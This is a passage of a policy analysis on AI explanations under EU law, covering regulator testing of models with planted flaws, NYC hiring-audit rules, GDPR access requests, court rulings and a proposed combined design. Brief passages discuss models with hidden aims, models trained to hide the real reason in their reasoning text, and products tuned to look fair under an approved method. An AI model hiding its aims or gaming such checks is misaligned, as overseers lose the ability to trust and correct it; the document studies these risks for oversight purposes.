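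- trials of those tools on altered copies of the same model, with flaws planted by people who are not involved in the inspection, and on unaltered copies to count false alarms;
- a false-negative rate for each type of flaw, meaning the share of planted flaws that the tool misses, next to the rate for the simplest alternative;
- staff who can run the tools, recognise a bad experiment and disagree with the developer.

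The false-negative rate determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A tool finds 42% of such aims and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%

With a tool that finds 90%, it would fall to about 1%. If nobody knows the false-negative rate, the regulator can't say how much a clean result should reduce concern.

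Measuring a tool's miss rate takes many trials. If a tool finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, it appears to miss 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 5%, the tool would have to find 59 of 59. That result would still cover only flaws like the planted ones. Flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find, so the planted set should include some produced by realistic training mistakes, such as exercises that reward the model for guessing passwords.

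The European Commission already has the legal power to demand most of this access. It is limited more by staffing, because the AI Office is small and preparing 59 altered copies of a frontier model would be a large project even for a developer. A developer could host a single set of altered copies that all the authorities inspecting its model could use, with an outside body choosing the flaws and keeping them secret. Each authority would still need a few people who could run the trials themselves and notice if the developer had made the flaws too easy to find.

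## Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

An explanation can get the analyst an interview only if the analyst finds out that software ranked the CV, asks the bank about it, receives a usable answer, challenges the decision and persuades someone to change it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions from organisations such as Microsoft, describes a similar sequence and adds that people must know that a way to contest the decision exists. If 70% of the wrongly rejected applicants who reached each of the analyst's five steps got past it, only about 17% would get past all five.

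Researchers have studied these steps very unevenly.

| Step | How good the evidence is | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that software was involved | Good for New York City, thin elsewhere | Few employers post a notice |
| Asking for an explanation | Almost none | We don't know what share of affected people ask |
| Getting a usable answer | Fairly good for personal data in general, thin for the logic of decisions | Many answers are late, incomplete or missing |
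| Spotting a problem and challenging the decision | Moderate for spotting unfairness in experiments, almost none for challenging real decisions | Much depends on what the explanation reveals |
| Getting the decision changed | Almost none | People who won in court mostly won information |

### New York City's notices and audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to tell applicants about them and to publish a yearly independent audit of how the tools treat people of different races and sexes. Applicants get no explanation of their own result. The law is meant to let applicants avoid employers with bad audits, which should push employers towards fairer tools.

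For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). The others may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two employers could use the same product and only one might have to publish an audit. Some may also have emailed their notices. An applicant who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided the law doesn't apply, or doesn't use such a tool.

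Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, but a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Applicants can't sue under Local Law 144. The city enforces it in response to complaints, and people are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about.

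The published audits are hard to find and interpret. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from the law's first 16 months. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. Some employers or auditors post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, so an applicant who complains late may be unable to find the results for the year they applied.

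Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.80, the warning level under the four-fifths rule. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below it once they allowed for applicants whose race or sex the employer didn't know. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 400 men and 400 women, and its tool advances 120 of the men and 108 of the women. The ratio is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of them were men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 were women, of whom 10 advanced, the ratio for everyone would be

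(118 / 500) ÷ (170 / 500) ≈ 0.69

The employer could honestly publish 0.90 without knowing this.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city promised to improve (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes apply to its enforcement in general, so it's too early to say whether job applicants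 will benefit.

Requiring employers to publish statistics about a whole system did little for job applicants in New York, because employers could decide whether the requirement applied to them and the regulator checked poorly. A right to an explanation would have the same weakness, because applicants who don't know that an employer uses the software have no reason to ask how it works.

### What companies send when people ask

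In Europe, people can already ask companies for their own data and for the logic of automated decisions. In the most relevant field study, Dexe and colleagues asked seven insurers, which covered 90–95% of the Swedish market, for "meaningful information" about how they set home insurance prices. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, three insurers explained nothing about the basic workings of the insurance, and three other responses came late without a legitimate reason. However, these pricing decisions may not have been solely automated, in which case the law's clearest duty to explain would not have applied.

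People also need to be persistent. The same review reports a study of data requests in which 56% of cases needed a reminder before the company sent a non-automated reply, and 13% needed more than four reminders. About 28% of the companies took 30 to 59 days to send a non-automated reply, although the law normally allows one month.

The privacy group noyb found worse results in its own cases. CADE's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled* reports that of 121 access requests since 2018, 16.5% got a satisfactory response, 53.7% got an incomplete one and nearly 30% got none. These figures probably overstate how often companies fail, because people whose requests go smoothly have little reason to involve a campaign group. But noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* argues that people without lawyers or the time to send several follow-ups would probably do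 worse than noyb's complainants. Bowyer (2022) also found non-compliance and poor-quality answers in a study of people's data requests to companies.

Most of this evidence is about personal data rather than explanations of decisions. It still matters to the analyst, who could use a data request to find the mistake about parental leave. If companies often fail to hand over data they already hold, they are unlikely to do better with explanations they would first have to produce.

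### What people have won in court

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a 2025 study from the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, examines disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU over which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. The study argues that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves many similar questions open. An earlier survey, Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), drew on more than 70 judgments, authority decisions and guidance documents.

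Collections like these show what people argue about, but not how often an ordinary request succeeds, because they leave out people who give up after an evasive reply and people who get a good explanation straight away.

In two Dutch rulings from 2021, drivers' right to an explanation depended on whether a decision was made solely by software. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber had asked how the companies' software made decisions about them. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which EU Law Analysis (2021) describes as the first such order under the GDPR. But it denied information about Uber's algorithm to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, because it concluded that those decisions weren't fully automated. The court accepted Uber's description of how it had made the decisions because the drivers had not disputed it. To get the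 information, they would have had to challenge that description, though they presumably knew very little about Uber's internal procedures.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the deactivated drivers, taking a stricter view of the human involvement Uber had claimed than the lower court had. It also ruled that Ola had wrongly refused requests for information. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

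The drivers won information from Ola, and CK's case over her phone contract ended the same way at the Court of Justice. Neither ruling established that the original decision was wrong, so the drivers and CK would still have needed to use the information to get a different result.

### Whether people notice an unfair decision

People tend to think they need an explanation to appeal. In interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant called the explanation "the foundation which you base your appeal on". Another pointed out that the explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

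A sufficiently frank explanation can lead people to see a decision as unfair. In a hiring experiment with 209 participants, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) compared decisions given with an openly discriminatory explanation, an explanation about the applicant's experience, or no explanation. Participants judged the discriminatory version much more unfair. The difference between the versions accounted for about a third of the variation in fairness ratings, a large effect. But as the study notes, employers wouldn't admit to illegal discrimination. A rejected applicant is more likely to be told that they lack experience.

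Some explanations can't reveal discrimination even if the company is honest. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) describes an experiment in which 800 people reacted to loan decisions, some of them sexist. The counterfactual explanation was identical for the sexist and non-sexist decisions because it mentioned only things an applicant could change, which excluded sex. Overall, 46% of respondents criticised the decision they saw, but those given the counterfactual explanation had no way to direct their criticism at the sexism.

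The type of explanation also affects what kind of problem people notice. In *Explaining Models*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with more than 160 online workers. They found that some styles of explanation were better at exposing unfairness across a whole model, and others at exposing inconsistent treatment of particular cases. People's existing views about algorithms also influenced their reactions, so two applicants could read the same explanation and disagree about whether to complain.

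People may recognise that a model is unfair and follow it anyway. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants made decisions with help from a biased model. Explanations significantly improved their ability to recognise unfairness when the model used gender directly, but made no significant difference when it used a proxy, meaning a feature that correlates with gender. A career gap is one such feature, since women take more parental leave than men. Explanations also made participants' own decisions significantly less equal between men and women, possibly by helping them rationalise the model's predictions.

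A newer experiment had better results with a different kind of explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave people making parole decisions a visual display of the model's bias. They decided significantly more fairly than people who worked alone or used the same AI without the display, and their positive predictions were more often correct. The display did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong, but with only 48 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction. The display also made the system harder to use. The participants benefited from information about how the model treats groups, which explanations given to applicants normally leave out and a regulator's file should contain.

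Participants in both experiments took the position of the recruiter, not the rejected applicant. Rejected applicants have a stronger reason to look for mistakes, so these results may exaggerate how readily they would accept a biased decision. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) notes that most studies examine whether an explanation makes a decision seem fair, without considering the person's right to contest it. Yurrita also wants explanations to cover why an organisation built and deployed the system, since someone may reasonably object to those reasons rather than to their score.

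### A "procedural sedative"?

If explanations mainly make people feel better about decisions, they could do harm. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, a column by a researcher at the Institute for Information Law, argues that the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case has pushed the GDPR's right in this direction. The argument runs as follows:

- The Court excluded information too technical for a layperson, including the mathematical formula, so companies produce and select the explanations themselves.
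- Companies would rather not be held responsible for mistakes, and complex models can yield several contradictory explanations to choose from.
- A company can cause delay by claiming a trade secret, because the authorities and judges who must assess the claim already have too much work.
- People can value being informed and heard even when it makes no difference to the outcome, so an agreeable explanation may calm them without helping them.

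Metikoš concludes that people have a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". This overstates the law, because a false account doesn't meet the Court's "actually applied" standard, and the Court's remark that a complex formula isn't enough by itself doesn't mean nobody may ever see one. The claim is much stronger as a description of what people can enforce, since an applicant who receives a plausible letter usually can't check it.

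Regulators could also make the right stricter. Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority says that nobody can currently explain opaque models, such as large neural networks, well enough, so organisations using them for these decisions are unlikely to meet their GDPR obligations. According to Digital Policy Alert, the draft lets companies limit an explanation to protect a genuine trade secret but not withhold it entirely. If the authority adopts and enforces this, a bank could not comply by sending a reassuring letter about a model it doesn't understand. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, goes further and would allow full automation only with interpretable models, for much the same reasons as Rudin. That seems too strict where someone can test a counterfactual on the model, but it is fair for an applicant who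 has only the letter.

Many people who make access requests get an incomplete answer or none at all, which is more likely to frustrate them than to calm them. The experiments offer some support for Metikoš's argument that explanations can pacify people, since explanations led people to go along with a biased model. But they also show that people object strongly when an explanation reveals discrimination.

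Counting complaints would not show whether explanations help people challenge decisions, because a good explanation should also discourage some people from complaining. Suppose a bank rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly.

| What applicants receive | Wrongly rejected applicants who complain | Correctly rejected applicants who complain | Total complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 200 |
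| A useful explanation | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 140 |
| A sedative | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 100 |

Complaints fall in both of the last two rows, but 30 more of the wrongly rejected applicants complain with the useful explanation, while ten fewer do with the sedative one. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to know which decisions were wrong, for instance by planting the errors themselves. None of the experiments above did this, so the sedative effect is plausible but not established.

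### Getting the decision changed

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that how much information someone needs to challenge a decision successfully depends on what went wrong. If the software recorded an applicant's parental leave as unemployment, the applicant needs only that record, but showing that the software weighs career gaps unfairly may require data about hundreds of other applicants. The paper adds that the relationship between the institution and the person challenging it is adversarial, because an institution that helps someone find its mistake may lose trust or face a claim for damages.

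Even then, the bank might not change its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes between a decision that is right about the person and one that is reasonable given the available facts and the risk of error the organisation accepts. A lender could turn down someone who would have repaid and still defend the refusal as reasonable given the information it had. An error in the record is easier to contest because it also undermines that defence.

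A lender can reconsider a loan months later, but an employer may have filled the job before the applicant gets an answer. The GDPR allows companies a month to reply, so an employer could comply with the law and still answer too late to help the applicant.

Credit refusals in the United States would be a good case for measuring whether explanations change outcomes, because lenders have had to give reasons for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that they could not avoid this duty by saying their model was too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. To find out whether applicants benefit from the duty, researchers would need to follow people who were refused and record how many dispute an error, get it corrected and later obtain a loan. They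 would also need a comparison group that received vaguer reasons, because someone who later gets a loan may have acted on the explanation or may just have had a pay rise.

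## Where the two demands conflict and how they might be combined

The letter that would help the analyst contest a rejection differs from the file that would help a regulator judge the screening product. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) work out from the AI Act which properties an explanation needs under each article. The table compares Article 86, on explanations to affected people, with Article 11 and Annex IV, on the technical file.

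| Property | Article 86 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One decision | The whole model |
| Timing | After the decision | Before sale |
| Names only factors that influenced the output | Required | Required |
| Misses no factor that influenced it | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required |
| Stays similar for similar cases | Required | Required |
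| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required |
| Is short | Required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Required |

Sovrano and colleagues then rated ten common explanation methods from 1 to 5 on these properties. They first removed any method with the wrong scope or timing. For Article 86, they removed partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature, because the plots don't describe any particular applicant. For the technical file, they removed four methods because they need a decision to explain. These were LIME, which fits a simple rule around one case, Anchors, which finds a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same result, and CEM and DiCE, which look for small differences in the input that would change the outcome.

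SHAP scores highest for both duties, at 0.80 out of 1 for Article 86 and 0.76 for the technical file. It can explain a single decision, and its explanations of many decisions can be combined to explain a whole model. It scored 5 for naming only factors that mattered, 5 for naming all of them, and 4 for stability. Anchors scored higher on brevity, and decision trees scored higher on detail.

These scores are judgements by Sovrano and colleagues, who had ChatGPT draft them, then reviewed the research and changed every one. They didn't run the methods on any model, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. They checked that the rankings stay stable under small changes in the weight given to each legal requirement, but they didn't check how errors in the scores would affect the rankings.

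SHAP's stability score of 4 seems too high, because Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on one loan applicant and got two entirely different lists of top reasons. If the score were 3, the same formula would give SHAP 0.72 for the technical file, just below the 0.73 for RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to guide its choice of if-then rules. If it were 1, the score DiCE and LIME received, SHAP would also lose first place for Article 86. RuleSHAP may also deserve a lower stability score because it depends on SHAP. The ranking is therefore reasonable for deciding which methods to test, but it is weak evidence for choosing one of them.

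Excluding counterfactual methods from the technical file also seems too strict, since a provider can record how often a method's counterfactuals were true in tests.

### Differences that only cost money

In most rows of the table, the two demands are compatible. A provider can test its product before sale and still help the bank explain a rejection afterwards. Someone can write technical prose for inspectors and plain prose for applicants. Doing both takes staff and money, but meeting one demand doesn't make the other harder to meet.

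The two duties may not need the same technique. Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* cites research suggesting that, for exam-monitoring software, documentation, instructions and organisational measures could satisfy the Act's transparency and oversight requirements without any explanation method. Cases are harder when serving one reader makes it more difficult to serve the other.

### A short letter and a complete account

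Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 itself as requiring an explanation that is short but leaves out nothing that mattered. If 30 features of the analyst's CV affected the score, a letter that lists only three omits 27, any of which might be unlawful or based on a mistake. Listing all 30 causes what Nannini calls information overload, in which people can't tell which item is worth contesting.

The best remedy is to write explanations in layers. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, propose that organisations use the impact assessments they must already carry out to produce "multi-layered explanations". The analyst might get half a page on the three largest factors and a full list on request, while the regulator gets a file that supports both. The half page should state how much it leaves out, as an Explanation Card states which conclusions the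 reader may draw. As with counterfactuals, the bank should register in advance its rule for choosing the three factors.

### Secrets

If the bank reveals that the phrase "stakeholder management" adds eight points, later applicants will put it in their CVs and the score will become less useful. Explaining exactly how the product detects commands hidden in CVs would help people hide them better, but an inspector needs to know both how the detection works and how many points the phrase adds.

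Nannini suggests disclosing selected parts of a system, such as how one variable affects the result, along with performance figures and anonymised examples. The bank could show how the score falls as a career gap lengthens and keep the rest of the formula secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union has given data protection authorities and courts the job of weighing secrecy against access for the undisclosed parts.

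Cryptography might eventually let applicants check more for themselves. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a company first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each decision, the company sends an explanation and a mathematical proof that it computed the explanation from those weights by the agreed method. The explanation relies on random samples, and the applicant supplies part of the random number that generates them. This stops the company from trying different samples until it likes the result. Producing a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds.

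The neural networks in these tests had two layers of 16 units each, far smaller than any language model. A valid proof also doesn't make LIME a good method, and Sovrano and colleagues gave it no score above 3. A company could still provide a valid proof after training a biased model whose explanations look innocent.

### Other people's data

The expert in CK's case wanted a year of other people's scores so that CK could check what the company told her. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that even a large collection of decisions and explanations may not be enough. Many explanations apply only to people similar to the recipient, so checking one requires finding such people. Suppose an explanation covers applicants who match the analyst on ten yes-or-no facts, and half of all applicants match on each. If the facts are independent, one applicant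 in 1,024 matches on all ten, so there is probably no match among the other 399 people who applied to the bank. With 20 facts, about one applicant in a million matches on all of them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users can't verify such explanations by pooling them, even if a campaign group organises the effort, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a group of similar people in this way. Their conclusion also suggests a way to protect privacy, since an authority with access to the model can create and score near-copies of the analyst's own CV and so needs far less information about strangers.

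This works only if the product scores each CV separately, because rerunning a comparison requires the other candidates' CVs. Tests for discrimination also require data about real people, sometimes including their ethnicity or health. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for some of this processing.

### Keeping records and deleting them

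Explaining the rejection two years later depends on full logs, including the analyst's CV. Yet the GDPR requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than necessary. Most of the 400 applicants will never complain, and their stored CVs could leak.

The bank could keep much less than the full file. The analyst already has the CV, so the bank could store only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The analyst would send the CV back with any complaint, and the bank could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same one. The bank could keep the job description and the instructions to the model, which contain nothing personal about the analyst. It could encrypt the extracted record and the output, and delete them once the time for bringing a claim has passed. However, an applicant who has lost the original file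 could no longer get an exact rerun.

### Updates

A technical file describes particular versions of a product. Suppose the provider tests its explanations in March, finds that 7% are misleading, and then replaces the underlying language model in June. The 7% figure can't honestly be cited in a letter sent in July. Freezing the product would keep the file accurate but delay security fixes and leave known mistakes in place.

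The provider can update the product if it gives every version a number, prints that number in each letter and repeats the tests after each change. If it uses 300 test CVs before and after a change, it would probably notice the error rate doubling from 7% to 14%, but it could easily miss a rise to 9%. Someone also has to keep the old version running for late complaints. Nannini mentions a proposed right to updated explanations, which would let people reassess a system over time, but an updated explanation wouldn't account for the original rejection.

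### Reasoning text as a letter and as evidence

A language model's raw reasoning might read "unemployed since 2023, may struggle to adapt". An applicant would find this hurtful, and the bank's lawyers would worry about it. Training the model to write more tactfully may teach it to omit the offending reason while still acting on it, and an inspector would then lose a useful clue.

The developer should therefore keep the raw text unchanged, have a separate step write a version for applicants, and check that version for omissions. But the Court of Justice treats data that an organisation generates about someone as personal data, so the analyst may be entitled to see the raw text too. If companies expect applicants to read it, they will again have a reason to polish it. I think applicants should still be able to see it, with a warning that it may not give the real reason. I also think regulators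 should ask developers whether they trained the model to make this text look acceptable.

### Binary governance

Some people think the two kinds of transparency depend on each other. In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) distinguishes three reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions. Dignitary concerns are about respect for people and their autonomy. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasons for a decision are legitimate, such as whether a career gap should count against anyone. Instrumental concerns are about preventing bad results, including error and bias.

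Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address dignity and justification, and that no single approach can address all three concerns. Kaminski proposes combining individual rights with "collaborative governance", in which public authorities and companies work together to regulate whole systems. Kaminski thinks this collaboration will fail unless the public and other outsiders can also hold it to account. The GDPR combines the two, and where it lacks that public accountability, individual rights can help make the regime legitimate. Kaminski also accepts that individual rights and collaborative governance will sometimes interfere with each other.

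Explanations to affected people and checks by regulators could each catch errors the other misses. In the earlier example of ten women wrongly rejected over parental leave, a regulator who checks 200 of the 2,000 records has about a 35% chance of missing all ten errors. If each woman sees her own record and has a 20% chance of complaining, there is an 11% chance that none of them complains. If the two checks are independent, there is about a 4% chance that both fail. One complaint would also tell the regulator what to look for, which could help the other nine women.

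If the women never see their records, each might have a 1% chance of complaining, and both checks would fail about 31% of the time. Individual rights therefore strengthen oversight only if people receive something they can check, and past access requests give little reason to assume they will.

### Nannini's map of the tensions

Nannini's framework explains why companies might resist such a system. It covers three groups: companies that provide or use AI, oversight bodies, and affected people together with the organisations that represent them. It sets out what each group wants from transparency and what each stands to gain or lose, then compares three settings.

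| Setting | Who reads the explanation | Risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | Its own engineers | Little legal, commercial or reputational risk |
| Oversight | Regulators and auditors | Legal liability, with secrets protected by confidentiality |
| Contact with affected people | Applicants and customers | Liability, exposed secrets and damage to its reputation |

This fits the evidence that engineers have been the main readers of explanations. A company that follows only its own interests will explain a system to its engineers first, to a regulator when it must, and to an applicant last.

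Nannini suggests that accuracy may matter less in internal explanations because they don't serve a legal purpose. That seems mistaken, since an engineer who trusts a false explanation may change the wrong part of the product. Nannini presents the framework as a conceptual tool that needs further testing, and it includes no method for weighing one group's losses against another's. But Nannini does point out that the AI Act contains no clear measure of whether an explanation is good enough, which any combined system would need.

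### One design for the job applicant

A combined system could start with the regulator's file. Before selling the product, the provider would choose an explanation method and test it. For a CV, the method might be to remove ten possible factors one at a time, rerun the product 20 times for each, and name the factor that made the largest difference. The provider would try this on 500 test CVs and check each explanation with several hundred new reruns. If 35 of the 500 explanations named a factor that didn't matter much, the error rate would be 7%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 10%. The file would record the method, the error rate and the product version, and a regulator or technical standard would set the highest acceptable error rate.

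After the rejection, the bank would send the analyst a short account:

- Software scored 400 CVs, and recruiters read only the 30 with the highest scores.
- The analyst scored 64, and the lowest score among those 30 was 75.
- The software recorded the analyst as unemployed for a year, which lowered the score more than any other factor tested.
- In tests, this kind of explanation was wrong about 7% of the time.
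- The analyst can correct the record, ask for a new score and complain to a named authority.

The score of 75 shows the analyst how far short the application fell without revealing anything about another candidate's CV. The analyst would reply that the year was parental leave, and the bank should then correct the record and rescore the application.

If the bank refused, an authority could rerun the case in confidence. The GDPR provisions quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union let data protection authorities obtain the information they need from the company responsible and from companies that process data for it. They also bind the authorities' staff to professional secrecy. With the kind of access described earlier for testing one decision, the authority would score the original and corrected records 200 times each on the archived version. It would tell the analyst whether the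 letter was accurate and whether the corrected CV would normally have reached 75, without releasing the formula.

The analyst would otherwise have to take the authority's word for this. EU rules for lawsuits about stolen trade secrets offer a possible compromise. A court can restrict who sees secret documents, but it must give access to at least one person from each side and to each side's lawyers. A similar rule could let the analyst's lawyer or an independent expert watch the rerun.

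### Where the design could fail

Annex IV does not require providers to report an error rate for explanations, and they can sell hiring software without any outsider reading its file. The design would therefore need a technical standard or a change in the law. Two authorities might also have to cooperate, because the one that receives the analyst's complaint may not have the power to demand the product's file.

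Approving one method in advance makes it harder for a company to pick whichever explanation suits it, but a provider could then train its product to look fair under that method, much like the manipulation that ExpProof can't prevent. Inspectors should therefore sometimes use a different method without announcing it. They should also ask for error rates by group, since an average of 7% could hide a rate of 20% for people with foreign degrees. A bank shouldn't be able to answer a complaint by saying that it used an approved method, because some of the people who complain will be among the 7%.

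Computing would cost relatively little. At the earlier estimate of about $6 for 400 runs, 200 runs for each of the 370 people whose CVs nobody read would cost about $1,100 per vacancy, or much less if the bank explained decisions only on request. Staff would cost more. If 2% of those people asked for an official rerun and each case took a day, one vacancy would take an official more than seven days. A bank with 100 such vacancies a year would occupy more than three full-time officials. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts that the ruling in CK's case will increase the burden on authorities. The bank would have to make most corrections itself, and the authority would handle only unresolved disputes and a random sample of the rest.

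The provider could spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and the employer could pay for the letters and the first rerun. Applicants should pay nothing, since many are out of work. Charging the employer whenever an official rerun proves its letter wrong would raise some money and encourage accurate letters, though it might lead employers to fight complaints harder. This design depends on thorough documentation, but the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplifies the documentation duties of small providers. It is least clear who would pay to keep old models available. The developer has no contract with the analyst and gains nothing from a rerun, so it will probably charge the provider or refuse unless the law requires it to help.
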